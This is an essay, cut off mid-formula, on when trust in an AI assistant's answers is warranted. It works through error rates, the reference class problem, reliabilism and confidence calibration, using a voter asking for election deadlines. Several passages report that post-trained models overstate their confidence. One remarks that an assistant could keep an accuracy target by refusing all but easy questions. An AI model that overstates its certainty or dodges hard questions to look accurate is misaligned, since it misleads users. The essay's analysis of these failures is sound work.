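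A confident, unqualified answer most naturally suggests a contract that every answer will be right. A single error breaks this contract, so no assistant with a known error rate above zero can keep it. Even a perfect test score is weak evidence for it. If an assistant makes no mistakes on 300 independent questions, its true error rate could still be about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, if a million voters asked it for a deadline, about ten thousand would get a wrong one. Only a guarantee built into the system could support this contract. For example, the system might copy every deadline from an official database and have no way of altering it, but the database would also have to be correct. The right attitude toward an ordinary assistant is warranted distrust in this contract, and people can hold that attitude while using the assistant every day.

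A weaker contract is that at least 95% of answers of a given kind are right. An assistant can keep this contract and still make mistakes. A representative test can support the contract if it is large enough. If an assistant gets 3 of 100 questions wrong, its true error rate could easily be above 5%. If it gets 30 of 1,000 wrong, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so it probably keeps the contract. The contract should also state how many questions the assistant must answer, since it could otherwise refuse all but the easiest.

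A measured error rate can warrant trust only if the test defines a right answer the way the user would. In the States United Democracy Center's winter tests, ChatGPT met a 95% standard for avoiding false statements but not one for completeness, because most of its lists of candidates for governor omitted at least one candidate.

Jacovi and colleagues think that people who trust a model to be correct usually want more than good average accuracy. They argue that users need access to the patterns that distinguish the model's correct answers from its mistakes. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, and an explanation showing that it is right more often for some groups of cases than for others. The explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, but the user can now anticipate where it will be right and trust it on those cases.

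An assistant could give the voter that access by keeping a third contract, which is to say so when it is unsure. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions and get 860 right. The first never expresses doubt, while the second expresses doubt about 200 answers, of which 120 are wrong and 80 are right. Of the second assistant's remaining 800 answers, 780 are right, or 97.5%. The two have the same error rate, but only the second lets her identify a large group of answers that meets the 95% standard.

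To test whether an assistant keeps this contract, testers need more than a single error rate. They have to record which answers came with an expression of doubt and which did not, then report how many in each group were wrong. Both figures matter because an assistant that expressed doubt about everything would never give a wrong answer without a warning, but its warnings would be useless. An assistant could also honestly report doubt whenever it had some internal sign of it and still be wrong in many cases where it had none, so the contract is valuable to the voter only if it includes a standard for answers given without any expression of doubt. Whether current models can meet such a standard is an empirical question.

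### Trust of the wrong strength or from the wrong cause

Suppose the voter's assistant is right 86% of the time, but she expects 99%. If its accuracy fell to 70%, she would expect 96%. Her trust depends on the assistant's capability, so it passes the causal test. But her trust is far too high in both cases, and she would accept many wrong dates. Ferrario and Loi write more generally that showing that trustworthiness causes trust "does not justify a specific level of trust".

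Jacovi and colleagues could reply that the voter trusts the assistant to meet a contract of 99% accuracy, which it can't do. Under this reply, the assistant isn't trustworthy with respect to that contract, so its trustworthiness can't cause her trust, and her trust is unwarranted. This fits their definition of warranted trust as trust caused by trustworthiness. But it doesn't fit their criterion for applying the definition, which requires only that changing the model's capability could change the trust. Their three-step experiment uses that criterion, so it would count her trust as partly warranted.

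The criterion is also too easy to meet. If an assistant became so bad that it gave February 31 as a registration deadline, almost anyone would trust it less. So almost all trust depends on capability to some extent, even trust that no realistic decline in capability would reduce.

Now suppose the voter's brother expects 95% of the answers to be right because they are well written, and 95% of them are right. His trust has the right strength, but if the assistant kept its style and its accuracy fell to 70%, he would still expect 95%. For Jacovi and colleagues, his trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a shopper trusts a website because of its polished design. Mehrotra and colleagues think such trust can be appropriate without being warranted, because their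 definition of appropriate trust only requires it to equal the system's actual trustworthiness.

The cause of the brother's trust matters even if he relies on the assistant exactly as much as he should. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a patient who trusts a reliable medical AI only because it is convenient. The patient gets a good recommendation, but someone who trusts in this way is likely to trust unreliable systems too. The brother, likewise, would trust the next well-spoken assistant just as much. Companies can also exploit this habit. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns that people can manipulate the cues that make a system seem trustworthy. Good prose is one such cue, and it is much easier to produce than accurate answers.

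Baier proposed a moral test for trust. Trust fails the test if learning what the other party relies on to maintain it would undermine it. If the brother learned that a company was relying on its assistant's prose to keep his trust, he would probably trust the company less. If the company relied on honest test results instead, finding that out would not undermine his trust.

Lee and See can also explain what is wrong with the brother's trust, though not by calibration alone. His trust has poor resolution, because it would be the same for a much worse assistant. Let c be an assistant's accuracy on some kind of question, and let t(c) be the accuracy a user would expect from it if its accuracy were c and everything else about it, such as its style, stayed the same. The voter has t(0.86) = 0.99 and t(0.70) = 0.96. Her brother has t(c) = 0.95 for any realistic c, and the actual accuracy happens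 to be 0.95. The causal criterion requires only that t(c) varies with c. Calibration requires that t(c) = c at the assistant's actual accuracy. Warranted trust should require that t(c) is close to c at every accuracy the assistant could realistically have. Neither the voter's trust nor her brother's meets this requirement.

So the causal account needs a condition about strength, which has to hold across realistic changes in the assistant. It also needs to explain how information about the assistant reaches the user. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* presents a 2025 model in which people judge a system's trustworthiness from cues. The judgment can go wrong if a cue is irrelevant or unavailable, or if the user doesn't notice it or use it properly. Fluent prose is available and hard to miss, but it has little relevance to whether a date is right. A published error rate is relevant,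 but users may never see it or may misread it, for instance by taking "95% accurate" to mean that the answers are safe to accept.

Ferrario and Loi's ideal is trust that is both justified and warranted in the causal sense. Justification helps users trust to the right degree, because evidence that 5% of answers are wrong supports expecting 95% to be right, not 99%. But it can't replace the causal condition. Suppose a company with a good reputation invents an error rate of 5%, and the true rate happens to be 5%. If a user believes the company, her trust is justified and has the right strength, but she is right only by luck. Ferrario and Loi compare such cases to Edmund Gettier's examples of justified beliefs that are true by accident, and think the cases have little practical interest. For AI assistants, they could be common. An honest error rate for one version of an assistant may stay online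 long after the company has replaced that version. If the new version happens to be equally accurate, a user who relies on the old figure is also right by luck.

A user who can state her reason for trusting an assistant can also notice more easily when that reason no longer applies. If the voter trusts the deadlines an assistant gives because testers checked them in all fifty states last month, she knows to look for a new test after the next update, and not to trust its tax advice on the same basis.

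## What an average error rate says about a single answer

An assistant that gets 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong has an error rate of 5%. In this example, 900 of the questions are common ones, such as when the polls close in a presidential election. The other 100 are obscure, such as when registration closes for a drainage-board election in one county. The assistant does much better on the common questions:

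| Kind of question | Asked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Obscure | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The 5% average is accurate, but neither kind of question has that error rate. The risk of a wrong answer is a fifth of the average for a voter who asks a common question and about eight times the average for one who asks an obscure question.

The average also depends on how many questions of each kind the testers included. If they had included 50 obscure questions instead of 100, the same assistant would have had an error rate of about 3%. If half of a user's questions are obscure, she should expect about 21% of the answers she gets to be wrong.

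In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why users might meet more errors than a test suggests. He compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are the questions it can answer correctly. Between pylons, the model has to estimate an answer from the known ones on either side, so long spans are riskier than short ones. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span under her feet averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If she can only tolerate an average of 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average makes it look safe. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which is safer, but she still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones.

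In this theoretical model, the gap between 5 and 6.8 arises because the engineer counts spans while the walker counts metres. If testers sampled the questions people ask, their average would match what users experience on average, but each user would still need to know which span her own question corresponds to.

### Which class a question belongs to

One could sort the voter's question about the drainage board into classes other than common and obscure. It is also about a date, one state and a local election, and the assistant may have a different error rate for each of these classes. This is the reference class problem. Every question belongs to many classes, and the probability that an answer is wrong seems to depend on which class one uses.

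Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the main rival views face versions of it, including subjectivism, the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. So even if the voter says that 5% is just how doubtful she feels, she still has to decide which statistics her doubt should follow. In a similar debate in medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors interpret a probability for one patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the issue and so doesn't solve it.

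Hans Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. This explains why the voter shouldn't use 5% once she realises that her question is obscure. But often no single class fits that description. An assistant might get 2% of questions about deadlines wrong and 20% of questions about local elections. The voter's question belongs to both classes, and neither contains the other. The test may include only five questions about deadlines in local elections, and even if the assistant got all five right, its true error rate on such questions could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. The narrowest class of all contains only her question and the answer she received. Its error rate is either 0% or 100%, and she would have to look up the deadline to find out which.

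A published error rate is most useful if the testers break it down by types of question that a user can recognise before she knows the answer, such as questions about local elections. Poor coverage in the training data is probably a better predictor of errors, but a voter can't tell whether her question is poorly covered.

### Whether a reliable process justifies belief

Philosophers who study justification face a closely related problem. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable.

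The voter's process is right 95% of the time if it is described as "believing what the assistant says", but 59% of the time if it is described as "believing what the assistant says about obscure elections". Both descriptions are true of the same belief, so before reliabilists can say whether the belief is justified, they need a principled way to choose between them, which is known as the generality problem.

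Describing the process behind a belief very narrowly makes reliabilism trivial. Someone who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them gets every answer wrong except 2 × 2, but "multiplying 2 by 2 by adding" is a perfectly reliable process. James Beebe proposed narrowing the description until no further factor would change the chance that the belief is true. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) proves that a statistical rule of this kind either gives no definite result or counts a process as reliable exactly when the belief it produces is true. In the second case, a person would be justified in believing an answer exactly when it was correct, which doesn't help her if she doesn't yet know whether it is.

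*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) considers other proposals, which choose the description based on what goes on in the believer's mind. These favour the broad description, because the user treats every answer the same way, by believing it. But the broad description is too demanding if it covers every input the system could receive. Buijsman cites a test in which an image-recognition system identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong. For example, it identified a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. People still seem justified in believing such a system about ordinary photographs.

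Buijsman's solution is to keep the broad description but measure its reliability only over cases where the input is similar to the actual one and the output either has similar content or should have had it. One type of system that classifies faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65% accurate for the group it handled worst. On Buijsman's view, a user can be justified in believing its output about a white man but not about someone else. Likewise, the voter can be justified in believing the assistant about when the polls close but not about the drainage board.

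This fits the example much better than the 5% does. But the difficulty returns, because we have to decide how similar the questions must be. If the range is too wide, we get the average again, and if it is too narrow, we get the trivial result again. Buijsman accepts that setting the range means balancing these two problems. Questions that look alike to a person may also be very different for a language model, as some of the experiments below show.

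### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. She doesn't need to understand how it works, just as a biologist can rely on a microscope without being able to build one.

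*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the theory as frequentist, but Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up yet. A good test score is evidence of this propensity but doesn't guarantee it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, list three kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

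1. Technical performance, which includes accuracy and how developers collected the data and checked the system.
2. Scientific practice, meaning how the system draws on established theories and knowledge.
3. Social acceptance, which a system earns when experts debate its outputs, try to replicate them and test them independently.

An error rate belongs under the first heading. ChatGPT takes election deadlines from an organisation that compiles them with officials, and this fact arguably belongs under the second.

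To show why accuracy isn't enough, Durán uses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, using more than 1,850 ID photographs. Durán reports an accuracy of about 95%, but that figure measures how often the network gives a random criminal's photograph a higher score than a random non-criminal's, not the share of photographs it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of the shape of their face.

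That seems right, but an ordinary reliabilist can explain it too. The pattern may come from how the researchers collected these photographs, and Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set. If it didn't, the network would be unreliable in the world despite its accuracy on the test. Computational reliabilism adds a list of places to look for such a failure before it happens.

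Durán and Pozzi discuss two objections to the theory. The first concerns rare failures. If a medical AI that is usually right tells a patient with cancer that he is healthy, the theory still counts the system as reliable, and it is unclear whether his doctors are entitled to keep relying on it. The second is that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so they give too much weight to the few they have. Durán and Pozzi call this "the tyranny of the few". Users of AI assistants are in this position, since a single percentage is often all they have.

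The theory has a more basic limitation when applied to the 1,000 questions. The same assistant produced all the answers, so if it counts as reliable, the voter is justified in believing every one of them. Reliabilists allow justified beliefs to be false, so they can accept that she would be justified in believing the nine wrong answers to common questions. It is much harder to accept that she would be justified in believing any answer to an obscure question, when 41% of the answers to such questions are wrong. To avoid this result, a defender would have to assess the assistant separately for each kind of question, which brings back the generality problem.

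### Strange errors

Two sources with the same error rate may not deserve the same weight. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgments right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. The oncologist says a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the AI says she isn't. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue, against simple reliabilism, that the AI's higher accuracy doesn't by itself make its judgment better justified, because it also matters what the errors are like.

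Paul Humphreys gives the example of Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a photograph shows a cube but, when he is wrong, may call the cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks that such a mistake should undermine our confidence in Roger's other judgments about cubes. Image classifiers make mistakes like this, though people normally don't. In one case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

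Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange when it results from a feature of the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and when it would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. We already have a rough idea of what a human expert's mistakes will be like, because we make similar ones, but we have no such background knowledge about a machine.

Their oncology case is not a good illustration, because a yes-or-no judgment leaves no room for a radical error, as they nearly concede elsewhere. But it does show that it can matter which cases the errors fall on. For a typical patient, if the two make their errors independently, the AI is right and the oncologist wrong in 4.95% of cases (0.99 × 0.05), and the reverse happens in 0.95% (0.01 × 0.95). So the AI is right in about 84% of their disagreements. But the oncologist may recognise the case as an easy one,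 of a kind she gets right 99.9% of the time. If the AI errs equally often on easy and hard cases, she is right in about 91% of disagreements over easy cases, despite being less accurate overall.

A reliabilist could say that this only shows that easy cases need a separate error rate. Rathkopf and Heinrichs can answer that strange errors, by definition, depend on features that people overlook, so nobody knows in advance which separate rates to measure. They also consider a proposal by Humphreys to accept only models whose outputs are always within a fixed distance of the truth. No finite test could establish that a model meets this standard, and the rule might exclude a very accurate model in favour of a less accurate one with more familiar mistakes.

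Their examples are mostly image classifiers, and language models don't always make strange errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models short problems about cause and effect, and then changed a single word. The changes affected the accuracy of both in similar ways. People who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so they weren't just guessing. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that human and machine judgment differ in seven ways, including that people reason about causes while language models rely on correlations. But different processes can fail on the same questions, so these differences don't show that a model's errors will be strange.

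The voter would notice if the assistant answered her question about the deadline with an unrelated word, so errors that obvious are less dangerous to her than plausible ones. A date that is wrong by a week looks normal. The error could be strange only in that the assistant made it just after answering a much harder question correctly.

### What people infer from the answers they have seen

Most users try an assistant on a few questions and guess how it will do on others, rather than consulting test results for each kind of question. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from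 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions were fairly predictable, and a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one. The revisions could also be badly mistaken. After seeing Llama-2 70B work out a football player's final position after several swaps, people became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

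Such mistakes can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve hard calculus problems may give it all her mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong. She would have used the first model only for arithmetic, which it can do.

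To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a program to predict people's beliefs and compared those beliefs with the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users required only 50% confidence before relying on an answer, and worst when they required 99%. The result at 99% is weak evidence because the models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also simulated users' beliefs instead of observing people at work, and all eight models are now obsolete.

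Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people misjudge AI because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions about another person.

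Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a human or ChatGPT and saw the result each time. Humans solved more of the easy problems (78%, against ChatGPT's 66%) but fewer of the hard ones (23% against 66%). At the end, 34% of participants chose ChatGPT for both kinds when it had a name and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box". The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so these percentages are rough. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

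A more recent study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less evidence that people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans. In the study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If people treat failure at an easy task as a sign of low ability, errors on simple diagrams should have lowered the bids more. The average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

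More errors lowered participants' bids, but by less than they would have if participants had expected the tool to keep performing as it had. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents, from 27 to 21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so doubts about their own skill may explain some of this.

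The voter could easily make the opposite mistake and infer too much from correct answers. If she asks the assistant 20 common questions, there is an 82% chance that it will answer all of them correctly (0.99²⁰). She would learn almost nothing from this about how it handles questions on drainage boards, though she may feel she has tested it thoroughly.

### The lottery puzzle

Even a voter who knows the right error rate for her question faces a puzzle about whether to believe the answer. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of common questions right, and she has its answers to 1,000 of them. If 99% accuracy justifies outright belief, she may believe each of the 1,000 answers. But she also knows that about ten of them are false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the answers are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

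Henry Kyburg raised the puzzle in 1961 with a lottery. Each ticket in a large lottery is almost certain to lose, so it seems rational to believe of each one that it will lose, although one of them must win. Three plausible principles lead to the trouble:

1. It is rational to believe anything that is probable enough.
2. If it is rational to believe each of several things, it is rational to believe all of them together.
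3. It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

One response is to keep the first principle and give up the second. On this view, often called the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe something if its probability is above some threshold, such as 95%. The voter can believe each answer to a common question without believing that they are all right. She shouldn't believe the answer about the drainage board, which has only a 59% chance of being right. The threshold also limits how many answers she can combine. If her plan for voting depends on six independent answers, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 94%, so she shouldn't believe that the whole plan is correct. The drawback is that she has 1,000 beliefs that she knows are very unlikely all to be true, and can't identify one that she should give up.

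Martin Smith rejects the first principle, arguing that justified belief needs what he calls normic support: given the evidence, the belief being false would require more explanation than it being true. If a lottery ticket wins, no special explanation is needed. If a careful newspaper prints the wrong winning number, something must have gone wrong, such as a typing error. So a reader can justifiably believe the number in the newspaper but can't justifiably believe, from the odds alone, that her ticket has lost, even if the newspaper makes mistakes more often than tickets win.

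For an assistant, normic support depends on where the answer comes from. If the assistant copies a deadline from an official database and the date is wrong, the error needs a special explanation. If it produces a plausible date for an election that its training data barely covers, an error needs none, since language models ordinarily fill such gaps with guesses. The voter can't tell from an accuracy of 99% which of these happened. Smith's view also keeps the second principle, with the awkward result that if each of 1,000 answers had normic support, she could justifiably believe that they were all right, even if that was extremely improbable.

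Another response requires sensitivity, a condition that Robert Nozick proposed for knowledge in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. A lottery ticket holder's belief that she has lost is insensitive before the result is announced, because she would believe it even if she had won. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used the idea in 2012 to explain why courts are reluctant to convict on statistics alone.

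The voter can check whether her belief is sensitive by asking what the assistant would have said if the deadline had been a week earlier. If it read the date on the state's current website, it would have given the earlier date, but if it was repeating a date from old training data, it would have given the same answer. Her belief could be sensitive in the first case but not the second, even if the assistant is equally accurate in both. But sensitivity may be too strict a requirement. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, although she would believe the same if it had got stuck on the way.

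Timothy Williamson's safety condition, which Buijsman quotes, instead requires that the person not believe anything false in any similar case. If the assistant gets even one very similar question wrong and she would believe that answer too, her belief isn't safe. Safety is a condition for knowledge, though, so her belief could be unsafe and still be justified.

The last response is to do without outright belief. The voter can consistently be 99% confident in each of the 1,000 answers and expect about ten to be wrong. She can still act on a date, since relying on something doesn't require believing it. Critics object that people can't track a probability for everything they think, so they need some beliefs that they take for granted. This response removes the puzzle but leaves the reference class problem. If the voter knows only the assistant's average error rate, she should be 95% confident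 in the date for the drainage-board election, but if she realises that the question is obscure, she should be 59% confident.

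## Whether assistants can tell which of their answers are wrong

A voter who doesn't realise that her question about the drainage board is obscure will trust the date the assistant gives her too much, but the assistant may have better evidence than she does about whether it is right. If its computation differs when it is guessing, it could report that difference as a level of confidence, and she wouldn't have to judge whether her question is obscure. Answers given with 60% confidence also form a reference class, and testers can measure how many of them are right.

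### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the assistant is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

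ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated assistant has an ECE of zero.

Yona and colleagues describe a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to accept, because it is the same for all of them.

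This model lacks discrimination, which researchers usually measure with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, while a coin toss scores 0.5, as does the model that always states 60%. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it stated 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but if 40% of its answers were wrong, its ECE would be about 0.4.

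If the assistant that gets 1% of common questions and 41% of obscure ones wrong stated 95% confidence in all 1,000 answers, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5. If it instead stated 99% confidence for the common questions and 59% for the obscure ones, its ECE would still be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.88. The assistant would warn the voter that its answer about the drainage board might be wrong only in the second case.

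Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers with a stated confidence of 93% are right 70% of the time, a developer can display 70% instead. But this relabelling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

A third measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The model that always states 60% scores 0.24, and it would score 0.40 if it always stated 100%. The Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination and accuracy together, so a good score doesn't show which of them is responsible.

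### How to get a confidence signal out of a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in B. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. Token probabilities can also be too high. A model that reasons at length before answering usually settles on an answer while reasoning, then repeats it with a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

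One way around the wording problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true" as the confidence signal. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models could judge their own answers fairly well this way. But when Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models a roughly even mix of true and invented answers and asked how confident they were that each was correct, the models tended to be overconfident.

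A method that takes more compute is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues took 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. GPT-5's consistency check on SimpleQA was a minimal version of this method, with two responses.

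The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which researchers call verbalized confidence. It requires only one response and works for models whose probabilities are hidden from users, as they often are for commercial assistants. However, the stated confidence is itself generated text and may not reflect any of the other three signals.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a small program that uses that activity to predict whether an answer is right.

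### What training does to these signals

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that, as a result, how often a model repeats an answer is a well-calibrated measure of how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model gives its most common answer to each question 70% of the time, but those answers are right for only 60% of the questions. The model would predict text better if it shifted some probability from those answers to others. Pretraining makes such improvements, so it should already have made one this simple.

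The model can make the shift only if it can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. That is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for a mathematics problem that takes ten steps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and give only partial proofs that it does.

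Their experiments support the argument. In more than 650 tests on models from four families, nearly all the pretrained models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and most of these were overconfident. In one set of three related models, the pretrained model and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on preferences between answers. Every assistant the voter could use has gone through post-training, so she can't assume that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

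Reasoning disrupts calibration in a different way. Pretrained models were underconfident when they worked through school mathematics step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave other answers, so agreement among attempts was well below 100%.

Post-training can also distort the confidence that models express in their answers. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and learns to produce more of those that earn a reward. If the reward, like most benchmark scores, counts only right answers, the model is not penalized for claiming certainty when it is wrong.

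### How accurate stated confidence is

Models from 2024 and earlier were usually overconfident, especially about hard questions. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that GPT-4o got 35% of expert-level chemistry questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.485. When they instead asked it to predict how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them, its ECE fell to 0.161. They also found that telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layman changed its stated confidence while its accuracy stayed about the same, so stated confidence depended at least partly on the assigned role.

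Newer models do better but are still overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Like people, the models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. One explanation is that confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, so it drops less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

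Michael and colleagues tested whether models can judge how likely their answers are to be right. They asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also had to state the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could calculate from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%. Over the whole test, reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150, though both kinds made about equally good guesses. The test favours the models because the difficulty of each question can be judged from the question itself, whereas a model can't tell as easily that it has little information about a topic such as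 a drainage board.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in the right place, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105) who had internet access and one minute per question. The worst score, 0.367, belonged to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. Its score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

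All of these models have since been replaced, and the results depend on how researchers ask for confidence. The percentages small models give are particularly uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

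A model may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar used probes to predict both a small pretrained model's accuracy and the confidence it would state. Both predictions worked to some extent, but they used almost unrelated patterns in the model's internal activity.

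But better access to a model's internals doesn't always help to identify errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a small forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe of its internals. Forecasts given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time. On the main test, the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093, but it was no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones (both AUROCs were about 0.76). Recalibrating the stated confidence might therefore have achieved much the same.

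### Rewarding accurate confidence

If post-training makes models overconfident because it rewards only right answers, developers could reward accurate confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual reward. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. The average reward is then

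p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

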